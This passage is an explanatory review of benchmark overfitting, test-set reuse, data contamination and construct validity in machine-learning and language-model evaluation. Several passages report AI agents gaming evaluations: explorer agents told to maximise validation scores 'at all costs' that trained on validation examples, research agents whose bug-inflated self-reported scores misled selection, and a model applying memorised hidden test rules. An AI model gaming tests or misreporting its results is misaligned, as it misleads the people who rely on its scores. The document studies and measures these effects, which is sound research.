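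The honest version reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards. The overfitted version did so on ten and came first on five of them. Overfitting raised the rank from 14th to first on the leaderboard for clearance by liver microsomes (how quickly liver enzymes break down a drug), and from 16th to second on the one for liver injury. It left the rank unchanged on six leaderboards and lowered it on one. These figures use each version's best rank across three stages of development, so even the honest version's results involve a little selection on the test set.

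These jumps are much larger than the ones Fregonara and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that Koleiev and colleagues tuned more. They searched through many groups of chemical features and then through settings, using earlier results to guide later choices in both searches. Test-tuning did not beat every existing entry. The most successful of these, MapLight, was in the top three on 17 of the 22 leaderboards. Koleiev and colleagues infer that the regular leaders probably owe their positions to better features or training methods. That is plausible, but the researchers overfitted only one family of models, and a stronger model tuned the same way might have done better.

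Koleiev and colleagues also found the same flaw, apparently accidental, in two real entries. A mistaken function call had split the full data set again before tuning, so some test molecules ended up in the validation set. After they corrected the split, one entry fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

### Random and adaptive search

The 36,000 models came from random search, in which no score influences the next configuration. Fregonara and colleagues chose it because published cases of test-tuning use it, but they note that methods which learn from earlier scores could inflate results more. Their models were also small by current standards, with at most 142 million parameters, and 30 configurations is a modest search. They reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations and 10,000 test items, and the inflation was still small compared with the spread between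 runs.

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed data from seven earlier studies to see how often an adaptive search ended with a model that did worse on new data than a model that had ranked first earlier in the search. This did not happen in about 60% of searches, but in about 10% the final model was worse than the first one tried. These figures exclude searches that barely improved on the starting point. The problem was more common with small data sets and with a single validation split.

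In one of these studies, Schneider and colleagues compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to predict which configuration to try next. Bayesian optimisation made this kind of mistake slightly more likely but considerably smaller. They also summarise an experiment by Schröder and colleagues, in which Bayesian optimisation produced a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search, and the part of the gap due to adaptation grew with the number of attempts. However, Bayesian optimisation also found slightly better models. Adaptive search may therefore make claims about the level of performance less reliable, even when it leads to a better model.

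AI agents that carry out machine-learning research also search adaptively. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which such agents entered past Kaggle competitions. Choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA2* attributes this apparent overfitting of the validation data mainly to noise in how the agents evaluated their models. The agents reported their own scores, which bugs sometimes inflated, and a candidate could also score well because of a lucky split of the data. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues used one fixed split, hid the answers from the agents and kept a separate set for the final choice, their agents kept improving with longer searches, from an average percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72.

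### The length of a model's description

One explanation for such mild overfitting is that successful models can be described in few bits. Only about 2ᵏ models can be described in k bits, so the error of the test score is at most of order √(k/n) for n test items, however the developer chose among those models.

A modern network has millions of parameters, and listing them all would make k far too large for the bound to be useful. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) counts only what a referee, an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created, would need to know to reproduce the result. This expert would understand "train with momentum 0.9", because that technique is older than ImageNet. Batch normalisation, which came later, would need a full explanation, since it may have become popular because it raised scores on benchmarks like ImageNet.

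They applied this to ResNet-152, an image-recognition network with an error rate of 4.49% on 50,000 ImageNet images. Their estimates of its description length ranged from 426 to 1,032 bits. The lower estimates assume that the expert already knows AlexNet, an influential 2012 network whose developers may have designed it without using that year's contest data. The resulting 95% upper confidence limits on the expected error rate range from 7.39% to 9.49%. If the longest estimate is right, the claim that ResNet-152 errs on fewer than one in ten such images passes with severity of at least 0.95, even if its designers adapted every choice to earlier scores. The bound does not establish that severity for the claim that the error rate is below 5%.

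*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes a June 2026 experiment that replaces the imaginary expert with an AI agent. One agent, the explorer, made up to several hundred attempts to improve a model and saw the model's score on a validation set after each one. The validation set served as a reused test set, and the researchers kept another set hidden to check for overfitting. Whenever the explorer set a new record, a second agent condensed the recipe into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, the reproducer, trained a new model using only this prompt and the training data. All three agents were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

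The length of the prompt limits how much the reproducer's model can depend on the validation set. For B tokens from a vocabulary of V possible tokens, the score of that model is, with probability 1 − δ, within

√( ((B + 1) · ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

of its expected score. This is a loose limit. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 validation items and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 20 percentage points, because the formula treats every string of 32 tokens as a possible recipe. The direct comparison between the two agents is more informative.

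Across eight data sets, which included census records, photographs and text, the reproducer matched the explorer to within 5% on 38 of 41 records at each of the two prompt lengths. With an empty prompt, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first record, so the prompts carried useful information. The explorer's own scores on the validation set and the hidden set stayed close throughout. These results are some evidence that adaptive search can be as harmless as random search, at least with validation sets of 5,000 items or more.

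In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. It did about as well on all eight data sets as it had with exact scores. With at most 50 submissions, the first seven records can occur in about 14 million ways. On the five classification tasks, the same kind of counting as for the Ladder gave 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.6 to 2.5 points either side of the score. Validation and hidden scores actually differed by at most 1.9 points. This guarantee applies to the explorer's model itself, unlike the limit based on prompt length.

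The researchers also tried to make the method fail by giving the explorer the validation examples themselves, telling it to maximise validation performance at all costs and, for several tasks, shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. On 38 of 102 records, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the hidden score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell short of the explorer on all 38, and on 6 of the other 64.

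Failure to reproduce a result from a short prompt is therefore a good sign of blatant overfitting, since these explorers had mostly trained on the validation examples. The experiment provides little evidence about milder cases, because a reproduction counted as failed only if it fell short by more than 5%, and every average inflation that Fregonara and colleagues measured was smaller than that. A model whose score was 2 points too high because of test-tuning could easily pass.

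The reproducer also differs from Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert because it has learned from years of research on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including techniques that spread because they scored well there. A short prompt shows that this explorer added little information about the validation set, but earlier researchers may already have extracted much more. The agents could also have memorised validation examples during their original training, which the researchers think is unlikely but cannot fully rule out. Neither problem affects the simulated gene-expression data, which the researchers generated themselves. On those data, the reproducer matched the explorer on all four records. For the public data sets, the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with examples collected after the agents' training ended.

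## Comparisons of old scores with scores on new test data

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. No controlled experiment can recreate that history, but researchers can look for its effects directly by collecting new test data by the same steps as the old, running the existing models on both, and comparing the scores. Nobody could have tuned those models against the new data, so the new scores should be free of any inflation from earlier tuning.

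A lower score on the new data can also have other causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a model's old and new observed scores into three gaps that add up to it:

- the adaptivity gap: old observed score − expected score on the old population;
- the distribution gap: expected score on the old population − expected score on the new population;
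- the generalization gap: expected score on the new population − new observed score.

Tuning against the old test set widens the adaptivity gap. The distribution gap appears if the new items are harder or easier than the old ones. The generalization gap is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point on 10,000 images at 95% confidence. One model's scores cannot distinguish the effect of tuning from a change in the data, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. If tuning had caused most of the loss, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning.

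### Image classifiers on new photographs

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000 images from the larger collection that the creators of CIFAR-10 had used. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, checked the ImageNet labels under nearly the same instructions as those used for the original dataset.

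On new test data, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% when only its first guess counted. When a correct answer anywhere in its top five guesses counted, it fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

However, the order of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model on the old images had led ResNet-152 by 4.6 points there and led by 5.2 points on the new images, although it fell to third place behind two close rivals. Models with higher old scores also lost fewer points. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was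 unlikely to explain the drops.

The slopes alone are weaker evidence than they look, because a model near 100% has fewer points to lose when the images get harder. Recht and colleagues give a simple model of difficulty that makes it possible to allow for this. In their model, a classifier with skill s gets a fraction

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

of the images right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the images' difficulty. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, the quantity in the outer brackets falls equally for every classifier. On CIFAR-10, it fell by about 0.45 both for the best model (from 2.14 to 1.70) and for the older method (from 1.06 to 0.62). A uniform increase in difficulty therefore accounts for both, with no sign that overfitting grew over the years. On ImageNet, it fell by 0.36 for the best model and 0.32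 for the weakest. That difference cost the best model about 1.4 points of accuracy, which might be a trace of overfitting or might mean that the new images vary more in difficulty.

Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a change in the data could produce such drops. At least ten workers had judged whether each candidate photograph belonged to its class, and the share who selected a photograph is its selection frequency. The original ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 71%. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using a different selection rule for each.

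| Rule for choosing new ImageNet images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varies by 14 points across the three sets, even though all of them contain correctly labeled photographs. A change in the data could therefore have caused the whole drop, but the variation does not prove that it did, because the matched set resembled the original images most closely in selection frequency and still had the largest drop. Recht and colleagues call the distribution gap their leading hypothesis. They also acknowledge that tuning may have inflated every model's old score by roughly the same amount, since this would leave the models' ranking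 unchanged.

Rankings can stay the same under a much larger change in the data. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes ImageNot, a set of noisy web data that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

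Detecting a constant inflation requires old and new items from the same random draw. Kaggle competitions provide these by dividing each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the items without knowing which part each belongs to, and they see only their public scores until the competition ends. The random split leaves no distribution gap, so any systematic difference between the two scores points to adaptation.

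In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average submission's two scores were within two points of each other, and the private score was higher about as often as it was lower. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one had a split that was not random and the other four had very little test data. Of those four, one had only 90 public items, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

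An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, the public scores of the top tenth were about one point too high. With roughly 60,000 public and 139,000 private items, a one-point gap is about four standard errors for a model fixed in advance, so some adaptation probably took place. They also calculated how often a random split would produce the gaps they saw. In the four largest competitions, improbably large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptation would produce this order, but the calculation assumes that each submission had its own random split, and they all shared one.

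This is good evidence that Kaggle scores were not routinely inflated by many points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting. But a competition ends at its deadline, so the results are not direct evidence of how a decade of reuse affects a public benchmark.

### Explanations for mild overfitting

Worst-case theorems allow much larger effects than these. Recht and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the difference. The Ladder explanation is that researchers respond only to clear improvements on the previous best score. The other is that standard methods produce too few distinct models to overfit the test set. They found little evidence to favour either.

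Mania and colleagues provide evidence for a related explanation, that models make similar mistakes. All 66 of the ImageNet models they compared got the same 27.8% of images right and the same 4.7% wrong. These images, nearly a third of the test set, don't affect which model scores highest, which leaves less room to pick a model that was merely lucky. The similarity persisted when they ran a program that designs networks for CIFAR-10 automatically, using earlier scores to guide its search. Any two of its 20 highest-scoring networks were, on average, both right or both wrong on 97.6% of images, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. By their calculation, this allows about 12 times as many networks to share a test set with the same guarantee, provided that the list of networks is fixed in advance.

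Feldman and colleagues tested how much protection ImageNet gets from its 1,000 classes by attacking it. They started with the predictions of a good existing classifier. Their most effective strategy was to consider only the classes it ranked highest for each image, since one of these was usually correct. This gained about 3 points after 5,000 queries on 50,000 images. The simple majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points from the same number of queries on a yes-or-no test of the same size. Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-intentioned developer would carry out an attack as sophisticated as theirs by accident.

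These results show that similarity and a large number of classes can limit overfitting, but not how much either helped keep overfitting mild on ImageNet. Both factors may also offer less protection on other tests. Many tests of language models have only four possible answers per question, and some contain only a few hundred questions.

### Contamination

A language model's training data may also be contaminated, meaning that it contains the test questions and their answers. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many test sets are freely available. Contamination violates the structural condition even if the developer tests only one model, once, and doesn't know that the items were in the data.

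Adaptive reuse works through the scores alone, so it remains a problem even when the test set is hidden and uncontaminated, as Allouah and Duchi point out. Limiting the number of submissions does nothing about memorised answers.

To demonstrate contamination, *CoEval* (2026) trained a small language model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then got 100% of them right, but only 74% of 100 fresh questions of the same kind. This 26-point gap overstates the effect of memorisation, because before the training the model had scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones. The fresh questions were evidently about 10 points harder for it, which leaves about 16 points for memorisation. The training also improved the model, since its score on the fresh questions rose by 21 points.

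Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for contamination in models that people used. They chose GSM8K, a popular public set of mathematical word problems, and hired people to write 1,205 similar problems without help from AI. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one in the number of steps per solution and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data were older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

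Since the new problems were no harder, a drop in a later model's score suggests overfitting. The largest drops were about 8 points, and chance alone would seldom produce a drop of more than about 3 points with test sets of this size. Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

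Zhang and colleagues then asked whether contamination explained the drops. A model usually assigns a high probability to text it has memorised. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models gave the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems, hardly overfitted. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers trained on data that resembled the benchmark or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Choosing by score is adaptive reuse, so a gap between scores on old and new items can show that a score is inflated but not why.

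### Recent comparisons with rewritten problems

GSM8K has since become easy for leading models. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used harder problems as well and generated the new versions automatically. A language model turned each old problem into a template and wrote two programs, one to choose new values and one to calculate the answer. The new version required the same kind of calculation, but a memorised answer would usually be wrong.

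All 16 models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on new versions of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, than on the originals. Average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.3%. The drop was half as large for the 2025 contest, which had been in circulation for less time.

Two other sets served as controls. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.35 points, so models could handle rewritten versions of familiar but easy problems. Accuracy stayed about the same on Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard as the AIME's but much less widely used. If rewriting had made hard problems harder, Beyond-AIME scores should have fallen too. Wrong answer keys are also an unlikely explanation, because experts solved and accepted all 220 AIME and Beyond-AIME items.

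Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with specific problems. The evidence is strong but rests on only 30 problems per contest. The reported confidence intervals treat the models as the sample, so they do not account for the possibility that a few templates produced awkward versions by chance and lowered all 16 scores. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of memorised solutions from that of years of tuning against the same contest. However, Cheng and colleagues describe two examples in which a model applied a feature of the original solution to new values for which it no longer worked, which looks more like memorisation than tuning.

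*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports more direct evidence of contamination. It examined four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained further to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then produced other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. One reproduced a typing error from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

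| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's ERNIE fell from first place to last. Its original HumanEval score of 100% is very poor evidence that it can write new programs, because 96% of the items had leaked. Its adjusted score of 3.7% is also a poor estimate of its ability, because the adjustment gives no credit for leaked problems that ERNIE could have solved anyway. The method also misses items that a model has memorised but does not happen to write out. ERNIE would have to be tested on new problems of the same kind to find out how much of its lead was real.

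The same researchers repeated two checks on assistants that work as software agents. MaxxBench alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Unlike the GSM1k and AIME comparisons, this one had no control for whether the changes made the tasks harder, so familiarity with the original tasks may not explain the whole drop.

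The other, more specific check used Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark whose hidden tests enforce some rules that the instructions do not mention. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated such rules while working on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. An automatic judge did the counting, and a stronger model may be better at guessing what a test will require. But good guessing would not explain the result of an earlier audit, cited in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, in which the model kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it.

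### Public and private items from one benchmark

Publishing part of a new benchmark and keeping the rest private takes less work than rebuilding an old one. Several benchmarks from 2026 do this, with mixed results. *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, found a correlation of about 0.97 between public and private scores across 47 model configurations, and no model stood out for doing better on the public part. *AusClinBench* (2026), on Australian clinical policy, reports 68.3% on public items and 72.0% on private ones, but says that this comparison is not a test of contamination.

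*MCP-Atlas* (2026) compares models' scores on 500 public and 500 private tasks that require software tools. The gap ranged from 0.8 points in favour of the private tasks to 9.6 points in favour of the public ones. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public tasks, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8. All but one model did better on the public tasks, so those tasks may just be somewhat easier. That would not explain the differences between companies, but with so few models per company, those differences could be partly due to chance. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a signal for auditors rather than as evidence of contamination.

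A small gap between old and new scores is informative only if the comparison would probably have revealed a large one. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), every agent scored at least as high on newly generated cases as on the public ones. But there were only 41 cases of each kind, and the strongest agents scored close to the maximum on both. One of them, Codex, scored 0.973 out of 1 on the public cases, so exposure to those cases can hardly have raised its score by much, though exposure might have a larger effect on a harder test.

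Suppose 1,000 tasks are split at random into 500 public and 500 private ones, and a model gets half of each set right. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3.2 percentage points. The claim that exposure raised the public score by less than 5 points passes with severity of about 0.94, but the claim that it raised the score by less than 2 points passes with severity of only about 0.74. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting both scores, their difference and the uncertainty separately for each model. An average over many models could easily hide one that had memorised the public items.

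Even a precise comparison that finds no gap between old and new scores supports only the conclusion that the old score is a fair estimate of performance on items of the same kind. New items from the same source share the weaknesses of the old ones. The cow classifier that had only learned to detect grass would do equally well on new photographs from the same collection. The lack of a gap is therefore weak evidence that a model has a broad ability such as recognising animals or reasoning mathematically.

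### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena constantly gets new test data because its users ask their own questions and vote on the answers. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work at Cohere, a company that competes on the site, argued that its scores were still inflated because companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Besides Meta's 27 private versions, the researchers found 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. They also entered two different late-stage versions of one Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them.

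Their simulation of the effect is less convincing. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from 20. If the versions' scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The simulated gain therefore depends mainly on how much they assume the versions differ.

LMArena made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raises the best score by only about 11 points, and that the effect fades as new votes come in. It also said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test privately as far as capacity allowed. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it added that the simulation doesn't distinguish finding a version that is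 really better, which is part of a benchmark's purpose, from finding one that was lucky.

The distinction is correct, and their estimate for luck is plausible. The much higher estimate of 45 points for the best of 27 versions came from models with a median of only 163 matches. The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so with 3,000 votes it would be about 10 points. That is still enough to overtake a close competitor, since Singh and colleagues found two identical copies of a model 17 points apart, with four other models between them. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. If the site pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an excess of 11 points only to about 7. Using only the fresh votes would remove the excess immediately.

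New votes cannot correct for model versions that are better only at pleasing Chatbot Arena's users. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from the site. When the share of such data rose from zero to 70%, a model's win rate against a competitor rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the style of the site, but other tasks benefited little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result may not apply to human votes. If it does, new votes would confirm the higher score, because they come from similar users asking similar questions.

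## Studies of tests whose data are independent but which do not test the claim

New test items protect a score against memorised answers and earlier tuning, but not against a shortcut that works equally well on them, such as detecting grass instead of cows.

Suppose a model gets 85% of 1,000 newly written items right, and its developer claims that it has a certain ability, but a model without the ability could average 86.4% by relying on a shortcut. Such a model would score 85% or more with probability about 0.9. The claim therefore passes with severity of at most 0.1, even though the test meets the structural condition. Severity could be lower still, because high severity requires a good score to be improbable under every way the claim could be false, and another shortcut might do even better.

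Adding more items of the same kind does not raise severity. With 10,000 items, the model with the shortcut would score at least 85% with probability above 0.9999, so severity falls below 0.0001. A bigger test helps rule out only explanations that predict a lower score. To raise severity, the developer needs items on which the shortcut fails.

When an animal solves a task, researchers who study animal minds have long tried to rule out explanations other than the ability being tested. They consider the animal's evolutionary history, its earlier training and its familiarity with the equipment. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) brought this practice to artificial agents. It recommends batteries of different tests as a partial solution, since a shortcut that works on one test may fail on another.

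### Tests that do not measure what they name

A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the ability or trait it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how the creators of language-model benchmarks address construct validity. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each article.

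About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

About 12% of the benchmarks used only items chosen for convenience, and another 27% used some. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME mathematics contest. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems contain numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. New problems from the same contest would have the same weakness.

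These figures describe what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, and a benchmark may be valid even if nobody has argued that it is. The reviewers' judgments also varied. On the 46 articles that two of them assessed, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turned one part of construct validity into a statistical test modelled on Mayo's severity requirement. Discriminant validity is the requirement that a tool not measure something else instead. For example, a tool for diagnosing depression should not merely pick out people with chronic pain. Coston's procedure compares how well a finished algorithm predicts "permissible" outcomes, which stand in for the intended target, and an "impermissible" one:

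1. Use separate data to convert the algorithm's scores into probabilities for each outcome.
2. For each person in the evaluation data, calculate how far off the probability for each outcome was.
3. Test whether the errors for the impermissible outcome tend to be larger than those for the permissible ones.

The algorithm passes if it clearly predicts a permissible outcome better than the impermissible one. An algorithm that predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well should rarely pass, so a pass is evidence that the algorithm does not have this particular fault. A failure is inconclusive, because there may be too little data.

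Coston tried the procedure on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the impermissible outcome was gender but not when it was race, which was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of people. A second model, which Coston had trained to hide race, did not pass either.

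The results for race are weaker evidence than they appear, because 93% of people in these data are white. If a model assigned scores at random, the first step would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, and the average error (measured by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes) would be about 0.25. For first-year grades, which Coston split at the median, the error would be about 0.69. A model with no information about race would therefore also have failed the test.

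Coston also reports a figure that does not depend on how many people are white. The first model gave a randomly chosen white person a higher score than a randomly chosen non-white person 89% of the time. It ranked people with good first-year grades above those with poor ones only 63% of the time, and people who passed the bar exam above those who did not 76% of the time. These figures, rather than the failed test, are good reason to worry that the model predicts race better than success.

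With several permissible outcomes, the procedure can also pass an algorithm that should fail. Suppose an algorithm predicts race better than it predicts first-year grades but worse than it predicts the other two permissible outcomes. Race would rank third of four, worse than the average rank of 2.5, so the algorithm would pass with enough data. But it has the fault by Coston's definition, because it predicts race better than it predicts one of the permissible outcomes.

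Coston also examined COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It did not pass for race or for being under 25, though it missed narrowly for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston stresses that a pass would not have ruled out other errors. The permissible outcome was re-arrest, which is a poor proxy for crime because many crimes go undetected and the police arrest some groups more readily than others.

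### Models prepared for the type of test

A student who practises multiple-choice exams will do better on a new multiple-choice exam without knowing more about the subject. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the same effect in language models. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about the type of test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data. They do not consider this cheating, and it need not involve any test items.

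One study compared 56 language models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on the GSM8K word problems. The researchers then trained all 56 models further on the same material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems. After this, the differences between newer and older models were small and not statistically significant.

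An experiment with question formats helps to rule out memorised answers as the main explanation for newer models' lead on MMLU. On ARC and HellaSwag, models usually see no list of options, and the evaluator checks which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the newer models had no clear lead in this format but a large one when the options were listed, as they are in MMLU. When they removed the list from MMLU, the lead there disappeared. The questions' content had not changed, so the lead on MMLU seems to have come mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions. The claim that the newer models knew more had therefore passed only a weak test, and new questions in the same format would not have made the test stronger.

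The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because practising 600,000 mathematics problems is also a way of learning mathematics. The newer models may really have been better at word problems when they were released. The result still undermines the claim that they made better use of computing power for some reason other than practice. Once all the models had practised, their GSM8K rankings changed by an average of 7.7 places.

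The later paper *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) recommends giving every model the same practice for each benchmark before testing it. In a post about the paper, Zhang (2026) reports that without such practice, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.52 across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which means that two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. Equal practice made the rankings more consistent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a test without practice is still useful to someone who wants to use a model as it is.

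Equal practice requires suitable training data, and the choice of data can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by over 16% depending on the data it had practised on. They therefore let each model practise on the test questions. The model first learns the format from one solved example. It then answers each of the other questions many times and is rewarded for giving its most common answer, without seeing the correct one.

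This procedure breaks the structural condition to make the comparison fairer. To check whether it inflated scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The models did almost equally well on both halves.

The study applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a small language model for mathematics, and to versions that other researchers had trained further to improve reasoning. In the published results, the versions with seven billion parameters led the original by about 27% on average. After every model was given practice training, the lead virtually vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the outputs of a much stronger model and kept its advantage. This makes the other results more convincing, because it shows the method does not erase every difference between models. But the main comparison covered only models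 with 1.5 and seven billion parameters, and results for the largest models may differ.

Unfamiliarity with a test can also hide a model's ability. On a benchmark of clinical cases, Wang and Heckel found that the original models scored poorly at first but reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after practice. A low score on an unfamiliar test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

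Training data can contain "semantic duplicates" of test items, which are examples that pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for them in the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They found duplicates of at least 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark, and of every problem in MBPP, an easier one. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

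They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a benchmark that requires reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which was not used in training. It did not rise on TrueDetective, a related benchmark. Even when only four in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, a rate that Spiesberger and colleagues consider realistic, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points.

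If the gain was confined to MuSR, the unseen half was a misleading test of general reasoning, even though its items were independent of the training data. The evidence that the gain did not carry over is weaker than the evidence for the gain. Olmo 3 got 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so it may have been too hard a benchmark to show a moderate improvement.

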